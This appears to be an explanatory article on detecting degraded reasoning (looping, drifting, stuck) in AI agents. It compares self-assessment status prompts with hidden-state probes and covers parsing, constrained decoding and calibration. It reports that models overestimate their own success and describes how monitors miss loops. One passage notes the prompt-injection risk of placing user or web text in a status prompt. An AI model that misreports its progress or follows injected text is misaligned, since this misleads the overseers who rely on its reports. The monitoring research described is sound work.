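# Asking a Language Model to Judge Its Own Progress, or Reading Its Hidden States: Two Ways to Detect Degraded Reasoning in AI Agents

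## Degraded reasoning in AI agents and two ways to watch for it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many rounds, called steps. In each step, the program sends the model a prompt with the task and a record of the work so far, and the model writes a response. Often the response calls for a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The program then runs the tool and adds the result to the record. Long tasks can take hundreds of steps, usually with nobody reading along.

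Agents sometimes go wrong without any error message. They keep producing fluent, plausible steps that no longer advance the task because they are looping, drifting or stuck. This failure, called degraded reasoning, wastes computing time and can mislead a supervisor who mistakes continued output for progress. Two kinds of monitor are meant to detect it. One pauses the agent at intervals and asks the agent's own model for a short status report. The other takes numbers the model already computes as it writes and feeds them to a small classifier called a probe. Khan and Khan (2026) ran both monitors on one agent in *The Cognitive Companion*, a small study from April 2026 that serves as the running example.

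### Looping, drifting and stuck

Khan and Khan count an agent as on track when each step adds reasoning, evidence or conclusions that earlier steps lacked. A looping agent revisits what it has already covered without making progress. A drifting agent moves away from the original task. A stuck agent makes no progress and its responses get worse, for example shorter or more hesitant. The traces below are invented, and in all of them the task is to repair a program whose date test fails.

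| Step | Looping | Drifting | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Runs the test; it fails at line 12 | Finds that line 12 swaps day and month | "The time zone may be the cause, or the language setting." |
| 5 | Opens the file and reads line 12 | Sees that the comments nearby are out of date | "Possibly the language setting. Hard to tell." |
| 6 | Runs the test; it fails at line 12 | Rewrites the comments | "More information needed." |
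| 7 | Opens the file and reads line 12 | Looks up a style guide for comments | "Unclear." |

Every step in the drifting trace would look reasonable on its own. The looping trace looks bad only because nothing changed between steps 4 and 6. If the agent had edited the file in step 5, it would have been right to run the test again.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an equally plain loop from a real run, in which an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server three times with the same arguments and got the same grid cell each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Later in the run it marked the server, and the loop ended.

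### Why models loop

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, attribute loops to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some decision point the training texts contain a circular move, such as restating a known fact, with probability *p*, and otherwise contain a move that makes progress. The circular move is easy to learn. The useful move differs from case to case, and a model that cannot tell *n* candidates apart gives each of them a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, restating gets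 0.3 and each candidate gets 0.14. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable move, so it restates the fact, returns to the same decision point and restates it again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. They trained a small model on a path-finding puzzle built with these numbers, and at temperature zero it reached the goal in about 5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for choosing a path at random.

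They also found a subtler cause. Even when all the options are equally good and easy to learn, the model develops a slight preference for one or two, and this preference tends to persist each time it returns to the same choice. One model, counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, reached a contradiction and started over, only to repeat the same mistake and reach the same contradiction several times in a row. Repetition also reinforces itself, since each round increases a model's confidence in continuing the repeated text.

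### How common loops are

Pipis and colleagues measured looping on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the much larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. The smaller model looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest.

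Khan and Khan open by claiming that agents degrade "at rates up to 30% on hard tasks". That figure comes from one small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, doing mathematics at temperature zero, with no agent involved. Their own agent ran at temperature 1.0, where Pipis and colleagues saw looping largely disappear. Even at that temperature, the small models' responses stayed much longer than the teacher model's, so the lack of verbatim repetition is weak evidence of efficient work.

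*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems chosen because they tend to cause loops, such as square roots to many digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 percent of the problems, and models accessed through a company's API looped on 5 to 23 percent. The gap was wider for loops of whole statements, which resemble an agent going in circles more than repeated digits do. Open reasoning models had these loops on 4 to 45 percent of the problems, and the others on under 5 percent. These results don't cleanly compare open models with commercial ones, because the second group includes DeepSeek and MiMo models, whose developers also publish the weights, and the two groups ran under different sampling settings. The choice of problems matters at least as much as the choice of model. On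 AIME problems, no open reasoning model looped more than 10 percent of the time, and nearly all the models in the second group had no loops.

These rates are for single long reasoning traces, which receive no tool results that could interrupt a loop. Tool-using agents also loop. Chen and colleagues (October 2026) counted a run as looping if the agent even once repeated a tool call with identical arguments and got an identical result. In CodeGym, a set of coding problems recast as tool-use tasks, that happened in 21 percent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash and 29 percent with the small open model Qwen3-8B. When the agents had to work from a summary of their earlier steps, as agents on long tasks often must, the rates rose to 34, 53 and 57 percent. Forgetting explains part of this. Deleting the record of the latest tool call raised Qwen3-8B's chance of immediately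 repeating that call from 3 to 49 percent.

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, where models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. In the hardest games, Gemini 3 looped 86 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 looped 92 percent. The definition is looser, since any second visit to a page counts. In nearly all the loops the team read, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the repetition, which suggests that a monitor could detect loops by asking the model. However, acknowledging the repetition did not reliably lead the model to change its strategy.

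In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) let seven newer, stronger models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5, choose every action in 134 simulated household tasks. Each model completed between 94 and 100 percent of the tasks. They report no loop rates for these runs, but an agent that completed a task cannot have stayed stuck in a loop. Loop rates depend on the model, the task, the agent's memory and the definition of a loop, so a single rate for agents in general would mean little.

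### What simple rules catch

The crudest safeguard is a step limit. LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default, according to Khan and Khan. A limit caps the cost of a run, but it applies whether the agent is making progress or looping.

Other rules detect repeated actions. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags a run when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) halt after more than three identical actions on the same page state, or after three invalid actions in a row. Yu and colleagues intercept a proposed action if the agent has already taken it twice in the same observed state. In one of their runs, an agent kept examining, opening and closing a microwave with an uncooled tomato inside. The rule stopped the third examination, a second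 model took the tomato out, and the run went on to finish.

Similar rules work on plain text. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, take the last 64 characters of a trace, find their nearest earlier occurrence and treat the distance between them as the cycle length. They then follow the pattern backwards and flag a loop if it covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Of the traces that used up a 32,000-token budget without reaching an answer, 94 percent contained such a loop. Detecting exact repetition takes little compute and requires neither a status report nor a probe.

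Rules of this kind miss an agent that repeats itself in different words. Duan and colleagues found that sentences begin to cycle in meaning before they cycle in wording. The rules also miss drift, because a drifting agent may never repeat an action. One agent in the web-agent study planned its whole route in advance, repeated itself less than the agent it was compared with, and often failed by adding irrelevant actions. Looser rules cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues found near-repeats, such as the same call with slightly different arguments, in 76 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs with full history, and these were more common in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed. Blocking repeats does not restore progress. With a blocker in place, in 71 percent of tasks Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as before, and its success rate stayed at 25 percent.

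### The two monitors

Self-assessment is a separate call to the agent's own model. Khan and Khan make this call every two steps, their check interval. It gives the model the three latest steps and a status prompt with fields for a status (looping, drifting, stuck or on track), a one-sentence reason, and guidance for the agent if it needs any. A token cap limits the reply to 80 tokens. A program then reads the status and, if there is trouble, adds the guidance to the agent's next prompt. If the program can't find a valid status, the result is a parse failure.

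The probe needs no extra call to the model. Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list using the tokens before it, and the result is called a hidden state. Gemma 4 E4B, the model in Khan and Khan's agent, has 42 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 2,560 numbers. A probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from labeled examples. Khan and Khan used proxy labels taken from self-assessment, so their probe learned to predict the model's self-assessment.

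The usual measure of such a score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.0. For example, suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good run, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An alarm that goes off at scores above 0.5 would still miss one of the two bad runs and flag one of the three good ones.

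The monitors can be compared on detection accuracy, computing overhead and the reliability of their output. Khan and Khan report overhead as the monitor's share of the combined running time of agent and monitor. A status report may be unreadable, or may come out differently if the program requests it twice. A probe always returns a number, but that number can lose its meaning when the tasks or the model change.

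### Three targets that studies mix

An accuracy figure also depends on what counted as a bad case. Some studies test whether the agent is currently in a loop, others whether it is making progress, and others whether the run will end in failure. The answers can easily differ for the same run. The drifting agent in the table, for example, makes no progress but is not in a loop. An agent can also progress steadily towards a wrong answer, or loop for a while and recover.

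Chen and colleagues' figures show how much two of these targets, looping and failure, can differ. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from summaries, 49 of its 103 looping runs failed (48 percent), compared with 23 of the other 197 (12 percent). A detector that identified looping runs without error would therefore have an AUROC of 1.0 for loops but only about 0.72 for failure on the same runs.

Differences in task difficulty can also make a monitor look better at predicting failure than it is. Suppose an agent nearly always fails at task A and nearly always succeeds at task B. A monitor that only tells the two tasks apart will have an excellent pooled AUROC, which is computed over the runs of both tasks together, even if it detects nothing about how a particular run is going. Within-task AUROC avoids this problem by comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model.

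## How a model is asked for its own status, and how the reply is parsed

The status prompt that Khan and Khan print contains the recent steps, an instruction to assess the agent's "cognitive state", and three lines for the model to fill in, labeled STATUS, REASON and GUIDANCE. The status must be LOOPING, DRIFTING, STUCK or ON_TRACK, and the guidance can be NONE.

Suppose the agent that keeps rerunning its date test has just finished step 6. The test failed in step 4, the agent looked at line 12 in step 5, and the same test failed again in step 6. The program copies these three steps into the prompt. If the check works, the reply contains the label LOOPING, a mention of the repeated test, and advice such as "Edit line 12 before you run the test again." The program finds the label and adds the advice to the agent's prompt for step 7, without indicating that a monitor wrote it.

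Khan and Khan lower the temperature to 0.3 for these calls. That choice involves a trade-off, as do the two-step check interval, the three-step window and the 80-token cap.

### The check interval

With checks after steps 2, 4 and 6, trouble that starts in step 3 continues through step 4 before the next check. If a check comes every *k* steps and trouble is equally likely to start at any step, the agent takes an average of (*k* − 1)/2 further steps before the next check, and at most *k* − 1. For *k* = 2, the average is half a step and the maximum is one; for *k* = 10, they are 4.5 and 9. If the check misses the problem, the agent takes another *k* steps before the next one.

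A shorter interval between checks reduces this delay but leads to more calls and more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly reports trouble in 10 percent of its checks on a healthy agent, then over 100 steps it will raise about five false alarms when it checks every two steps and about one when it checks every ten.

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, ran into this problem with its loop detector. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how the detector works. Simple rules stop the agent after five identical tool calls or ten identical chunks of text. After thirty turns, a language model also starts checking for subtler loops, at an interval that adapts to the run. A code change titled *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) moved the first model check from turn 30 to turn 40 and raised the default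 interval from three turns to ten, because the detector had been flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding the same header to many files. Khan and Khan's main runs last only six steps, so an interval of ten would have left them with no checks.

### What the model gets to read

The windows for steps 2 to 4 and 4 to 6 overlap by one step, so the monitor covers every step. But a three-step window can show a repeated action only if the loop is at most two steps long. An agent that cycles through three different actions (A, B, C, A, B, C) never repeats one within three consecutive steps. The model would have to infer the loop from hints in the wording.

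Slow drift is also hard to see because the recent steps can fit together well. By step 8, the drifting agent from the earlier example might have rewritten some comments, looked up a style guide and started to apply it. These steps are a problem only because the task was to repair a failing test, and the steps that dealt with the test are no longer in the window. A longer window would help with both problems, but it would make the prompt longer on every check.

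The model also needs to know the task, but Khan and Khan's printed prompt has no line for it. They define the step history in one passage as the agent's prompts and responses, which may include the task. In another they define it as the responses alone, so the model would have to judge whether the agent has strayed from a task the model cannot see. SandyTao520 lists the same omission first among the causes of Gemini CLI's false alarms. The checking model was given the recent turns but not the user's request, so it could not tell a deliberate batch job from a loop. The fix puts the original request at the start of the status prompt.

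That fix created a smaller problem. An automated reviewer flagged that a user's request could contain text that the checking model would follow as an instruction, so the developer enclosed the request in tags that mark it as the user's. The same risk applies to any status prompt that includes text from web pages or files the agent has read.

### Temperature

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to 1. If the model gives ON_TRACK a probability of 0.6 and LOOPING 0.4, Khan and Khan's setting of 0.3 changes these to about 0.79 and 0.21. Two requests about the same steps would then return different labels 33 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent at the agent's own temperature of 1.0.

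A low temperature therefore makes the label more repeatable and keeps the model closer to the requested format, but it doesn't correct a model that is more likely to give the wrong label. If the agent in this example is looping, a monitor at temperature zero still answers ON_TRACK, and asking again won't help. Fixed settings also don't fully guarantee the same reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) changed only the routine that computes the model's attention layers, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

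### Which field comes first

Eighty tokens is roughly 60 English words, which leaves little room for a label, a reason and a piece of advice. The model writes the fields in order, so if the reply is too long, the cap cuts off the later ones first. The invented reply below follows Khan and Khan's order and stops at about 80 tokens.

```
STATUS: LOOPING
REASON: The agent ran the date test in steps 4 and 6 with the
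same result and opened the same file in between without changing
anything.
GUIDANCE: Do not run the test again until you have changed the
file. Compare the order of day and month in line 12 with the order
that the test expects, correct whichever one is wrong,
```

The label is intact because the model wrote it within the first ten tokens, but the advice stops mid-sentence. A program can detect this by checking the finish reason, a field in which the server records whether the reply ended naturally or hit the limit. Without that check, the program would paste the incomplete advice into the agent's next prompt.

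The weakness of this order is that the model commits to a label before it has written any reasoning. The sentence after REASON can explain the label but can no longer change it. Reversing the fields lets the model work through the evidence first, with this result:

```
REASON: In step 4 the agent ran the date test, which failed at
line 12. In step 5 it opened the file and read line 12 but did not
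edit it. In step 6 it ran the same test again and got the same
failure. Because nothing changed between the two runs, the second
one added no new information, and the agent appears to be
```

The prompt specified one sentence, but the model wrote four. Its reply ended just before it gave the right answer, so the program found no status and recorded a parse failure.

Answering before reasoning lowers a model's accuracy far more on hard problems than on simple judgments. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems and forced it to reply with a function call, a structured format that left no room for visible reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 60 percent to 10 percent. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to label film reviews as positive or negative in exactly one word, and the models were right on 82 to 95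 percent of them. Spotting the same failed test twice in three steps is probably closer to labeling film reviews, but deciding whether an unusual step is a detour or a useful experiment may need some reasoning first.

The text format also affects whether a program can read a truncated reply. With Khan and Khan's plain lines, a program can still read the first line if the last is cut off. JSON, the usual format for passing data between programs, needs matching quotation marks and braces, so an ordinary JSON parser rejects the whole of a truncated reply, even if the status came first. In *templar* (2026), a system that derives report templates for radiologists, 115 of 409 replies from locally run models (28 percent) failed to parse as JSON, mostly because of truncation. Those replies could run to thousands of tokens, so the rate is a poor guide to how often short status reports would fail.

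### Models that think before they answer

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before the visible reply, and this trace usually counts towards the token cap. Such a model can use all 80 tokens on the trace and never write the word STATUS. Khan and Khan don't mention a thinking mode.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under a cap of 256 tokens, over three times Khan and Khan's, 98.6 percent of the replies with thinking on hit the limit. Accuracy was 18 percent, compared with 87.5 percent under the same cap with thinking off. At 512 tokens, 37 percent of the replies with thinking on finished, and 99 percent of those were correct. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, finished only 0.7 percent of its replies within 512 tokens because it thought for longer.

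Mathematics probably takes more thinking than a status report, but similar problems occur in other tasks. *Same question, different history* (2026), which put history questions to language models, got complete answers from GLM-5.1 in about 23 percent of cases with thinking on and a fixed output budget. With thinking off, the share rose to about 95 percent. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of 234 first attempts (18 percent) came back empty because the model had used up its token allowance. The paper advises against any allowance below 2,000 tokens for a thinking model with a long prompt, and notes that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer reasoning. This is a problem for a monitor because its prompt gets noisier as the agent's steps do.

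Asking the model to think briefly doesn't solve the problem. When Luv Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its thinking under 256 tokens, it used 433 on average and exceeded the target on 82.5 percent of problems. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), small thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes kept reasoning without end, so the evaluators forced them to stop after 32,000 tokens.

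The simplest remedy is to turn thinking off, but that brings back the problem of judging without reasoning. Another is to give the reasoning and the answer separate token budgets. Nie and colleagues let the model think up to a limit, then pass the trace, finished or not, to a second call with thinking off that only writes the answer. On competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 71 to 74 percent with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens.

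*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) extracts answers from unfinished reasoning in a similar way. In one version, a new request shows the model its reasoning so far and allows 48 tokens for a multiple-choice answer and a confidence score. In the other, the program closes the thinking block, starts the model's reply with "Answer:" and lets the model generate four tokens. A monitor could start the reply with "STATUS:" instead, so that the label would always come first, even after a long trace.

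### What an unreadable reply costs

The program also has to handle unreadable replies, in which it can't find a valid status. Suppose that 10 percent of all replies are unreadable, and that in the readable ones the model reports trouble in 80 percent of checks on a degraded agent and 10 percent of checks on a healthy one.

If the program treats an unreadable reply as "on track", it can detect trouble only in the 90 percent of replies it can read. The detection rate falls to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the program treats an unreadable reply as an alarm, both rates are 0.10 higher than this, at 0.82 for detection and 0.19 for false alarms.

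In 1,000 checks, 100 of them on a degraded agent, the second rule catches ten more cases of degradation than the first but raises 90 more false alarms.

Unreadable replies may be more common when the agent is degraded, because the degraded model has to read its own confused steps to write the report. The calculation so far assumes that they are spread evenly. *The Copy Ceiling*'s observation about noisy prompts also suggests an uneven spread, although it doesn't come from a looping agent. Suppose that 30 of the 100 checks on a degraded agent are unreadable, and 70 of the 900 on a healthy one. The overall rate is still 10 percent.

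| Unreadable replies | Treated as | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 80 of 170 |
| Spread evenly | On track | 0.72 | 0.09 | 72 of 153 |
| Spread evenly | Alarm | 0.82 | 0.19 | 82 of 253 |
| Clustered | On track | 0.56 | 0.09 | 56 of 139 |
| Clustered | Alarm | 0.86 | 0.17 | 86 of 239 |

If unreadable replies cluster in degraded steps, counting them as "on track" misses nearly half of the degraded cases. An unreadable reply is then also evidence of degradation, because 30 percent of such replies come from a degraded agent, compared with 10 percent of checks overall. A program can detect this clustering only if it logs unreadable replies as a separate category instead of converting them to "on track". In Khan and Khan's study, this choice also affects the probe, because its training labels come from these status reports. A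 wrongly converted reply would label a degraded step as healthy in the probe's training data.

### How often replies fail

Khan and Khan write that they chose the temperature and the token cap "to ensure parsing reliability", but they report no parse-failure rate and no fallback rule. The low temperature may well help. The cap keeps replies short, but it can also make a reply unparseable by cutting it off, as the example with REASON first showed.

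Measurements from other studies vary widely. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text into JSON. Nineteen of them returned invalid JSON in fewer than 2 percent of replies, and six of those never did. GPT-OSS 20B returned invalid JSON in 13.2 percent of replies. Valid JSON can still lack a required field. Gemma-4-31B, a larger relative of the model in Khan and Khan's agent, met the full specification 94.5 percent of the time.

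Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, found much higher failure rates with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The prompt described the required JSON, and a program rejected any reply that broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3.5 percent of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 66.1 percent. The rules, which limited the length of each text field and the characters allowed in names, were far stricter than a status prompt's.

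In 681 of the 1,126 failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a code fence, the marks that make text display as code. Removing the fence made 48 percent of these replies valid. The others contained a second error, usually text that was too long. Models with similar failure rates also failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly returned the description of the format instead of filling it in, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded the length limits.

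A more tolerant parser avoids many of these failures. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared reply formats for models that judge other models' output. In a test with 15 items, models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdict in brackets or included the requested JSON somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else. In *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026), 3.2 percent of replies were malformed JSON, and searching them for the most important fields reduced the unusable share to 0.8 percent.

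Tolerant parsing can produce the wrong label. A program that searches the whole reply for the first of the four labels would read "The agent is not looping" as LOOPING. It would also misread a reply in which the model copied out the format description with all four labels, as GPT-4o did in Amit Verma's tests. It is safer to accept a reply only if the STATUS line contains exactly one label.

Better prompts also help. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) reduced Llama-3's unparsable replies from 16 to 2 percent by showing the model correctly formatted examples and telling it to output only valid JSON. Examples add little to the reply's length, so they suit prompts with a small cap on reply length.

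### Retries

The program can also ask again when it can't read a reply. If each attempt fails independently 10 percent of the time, one retry reduces unreadable replies to 1 percent and brings the detection rate in the worked example back up to about 0.79, even if the remaining unreadable replies are counted as "on track". Checks then take an average of 1.1 calls each.

Real failures are not independent. In Amit Verma's study, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because of a code fence. After the program returned the error message, 240 of the second attempts were valid, and 451 cases eventually succeeded. The other 24 failed all four attempts. In each of them, one field was too long every time, but as long as the fence was there, the error message mentioned only invalid JSON and not the length.

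If a status report hits its cap and the program repeats the request with the same 80-token cap and a low temperature, the new reply will probably run out of space as well. *The Copy Ceiling* used a cap of 4,096 tokens and doubled it for the retry, which reduced the share of lost questions to between 1.8 and 5.4 percent. For a monitor, a retry that switches off thinking or asks for the label alone would use fewer tokens.

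### Forcing the format

Constrained decoding prevents most format errors. Before the model chooses each token, the server works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest. Some companies offer this as a strict schema, a formal description of the fields and their permitted values. *Prober.ai* (2026), a writing tutor, sends one to OpenAI's service with every request. The schema lets the model leave some fields empty. A schema for a status report would allow four labels for the status, a short text for the reason, and either a text or an empty value for the guidance.

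For example, suppose the agent is looping and each label is a single token. The model gives ON_TRACK a probability of 0.30, LOOPING 0.15, DRIFTING 0.03 and STUCK 0.02. The remaining 0.50 goes to tokens that would start something else, such as a sentence of analysis. The server removes those tokens and divides the label probabilities by 0.50, which gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a constraint never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. In the example, the constraint makes every reply readable and doubles the probability of the correct label from 0.15 to 0.30. It also doubles the combined probability of the wrong labels, from 0.35 to 0.70.

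Constrained decoding can greatly increase the share of replies that follow the required format. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79 to 100 percent of replies fit the schema, depending on the model. With constraints, all of them did. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, constraints raised Gemma 2 9B's rate of parsable JSON from 0.2 to 100 percent. But the guarantee only holds for replies that finish. Even with constraints, Qwen3.5-2B produced parsable JSON for only 88.4 percent of the same problems, presumably because the other replies reached the length limit. A status report cut off by its token limit would also fail to parse, even with a strict schema.

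A schema doesn't ensure that a reply's content is right. One of Chavan's tasks required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and constraints didn't fix this because the schema accepted a single call. Another model made both calls under constraints, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A GUIDANCE field could also fit the schema and say nothing useful. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict schema with a plain prompt for agents that take customers' orders. The share of orders with the right content went from 83.0 to 81.3 percent for the best model and from 31.7 to 36.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and neither change was statistically significant.

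Luv Verma's results on tool calls suggest that replies with a broken format also tend to have worse content. Without constraints, 84.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's calls were in a valid format and 52 percent were correct, so about 62 percent of the valid calls were correct. Constraints made all calls valid but raised the share of correct calls by only 5.5 percentage points. If the calls that were already valid stayed the same, only about 35 percent of the newly valid calls were correct.

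This affects the choice between a fallback rule and a strict schema. Suppose a strict schema turns the 10 percent of replies that were unreadable in the worked example into pure guesses, half of them alarms. The detection rate is then 0.77 and the false-alarm rate is 0.14. Both fall between the rates for the two fallback rules, but the program can no longer separate the unreliable replies from the rest.

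### Whether a required format makes the judgment worse

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format also worsens the reasoning behind the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form replies with JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. Just asking for a format in the prompt lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) by between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. In a direct comparison, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, improved slightly when asked for a format.

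Luv Verma found the opposite pattern on GSM8K. Asking for JSON raised the scores of two of three models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Constrained decoding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3, for reasons that can't be determined from the experiment. In an earlier version of the experiment, thinking mode was on and the token limit cut off Qwen3-8B's answers, which made the format appear to have a 27-point effect until Verma noticed the problem.

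Nguyen and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B rose from 42 to 72 percent on the same benchmark when they forced its JSON to be valid and its answer to be a whole number. This model is an earlier version of the one that lost 25 points in Verma's test. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues want to measure reasoning, so they search an unparsable reply for the answer and give credit if they find it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count such a reply as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' method is closer to how a monitor with a strict parser works, since it can't act on a verdict it can't read, while Lee and colleagues' is closer to a monitor with a tolerant parser.

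The effect may be very small for short labels. In the test with film reviews, limiting the models to the two labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when Nguyen and colleagues asked for "Positive" or "Negative" and permitted only other words, such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". So if a status prompt asks for ON_TRACK, the schema should permit exactly that label.

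When a format reduces accuracy, Lee and colleagues recover most of the loss by separating reasoning from formatting. The model either answers freely and reformats its answer in a second call, or thinks at length before writing the formatted reply. A monitor could do either, but the first option doubles the number of calls and the second needs far more than 80 tokens.

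## How well models judge their own progress

A model's status report can be readable but wrong, and how often this happens depends on what the model has to judge. Noticing that the last two tool calls were identical should be easier than predicting whether a long run will succeed. A model may also judge its own work differently from another model's. Most of the careful measurements so far test how well models predict success.

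### Estimates before, during and after a run

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run tests.

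Before the run, the second agent saw only the task and the project. After 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, it also saw the work so far and received a prompt, much like a status prompt, about whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. At the end it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a final variant, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table gives the AUROC for each stage, with the average estimate in brackets.

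| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the run | 0.62 (70%) | 0.53 (99%) | 0.64 (64%) |
| After 25% of steps | 0.53 (67%) | 0.49 (87%) | 0.62 (58%) |
| After 50% of steps | 0.51 (63%) | 0.64 (80%) | 0.52 (37%) |
| After 75% of steps | 0.53 (47%) | 0.64 (67%) | 0.52 (17%) |
| After the run | 0.58 (73%) | 0.51 (77%) | 0.55 (61%) |
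| After the run, looking for bugs | 0.55 (61%) | 0.57 (62%) | 0.64 (47%) |

The mid-run AUROCs range from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.64, and even the highest are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's pre-run AUROC of 0.64 is 0.49 to 0.78, and the mid-run intervals are probably about as wide.

These are also pooled AUROCs, so part of any signal may come from differences between tasks. Before a run starts, a model can judge only the task's difficulty. Yet for all three models, estimates made then separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review of the finished patch did. The differences are too small to be statistically significant, but if seeing the run had helped the models much in judging how it was going, the later estimates should have been clearly better.

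In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the run, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the same model estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch focuses the model on how the code looks and away from what could go wrong.

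The estimates were also far too high. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or more, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30 percent. A model that nearly always expects success will rarely raise an alarm when used as a monitor.

Confidence fell during 71 percent of GPT's runs and 97 percent of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". These drops did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, as the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. At the 75 percent mark its average estimate was 17 percent, so an alarm for estimates below 50 percent would have gone off in at least about two-thirds of its runs, whether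 or not they were in trouble. The average rose back to 61 percent once the patch was finished, perhaps because half-finished work looks worse than finished work.

### What looking for bugs changes

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of tasks succeed when it estimates a 70 percent chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. If GPT had estimated 35 percent, its actual success rate, for every task, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average but had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

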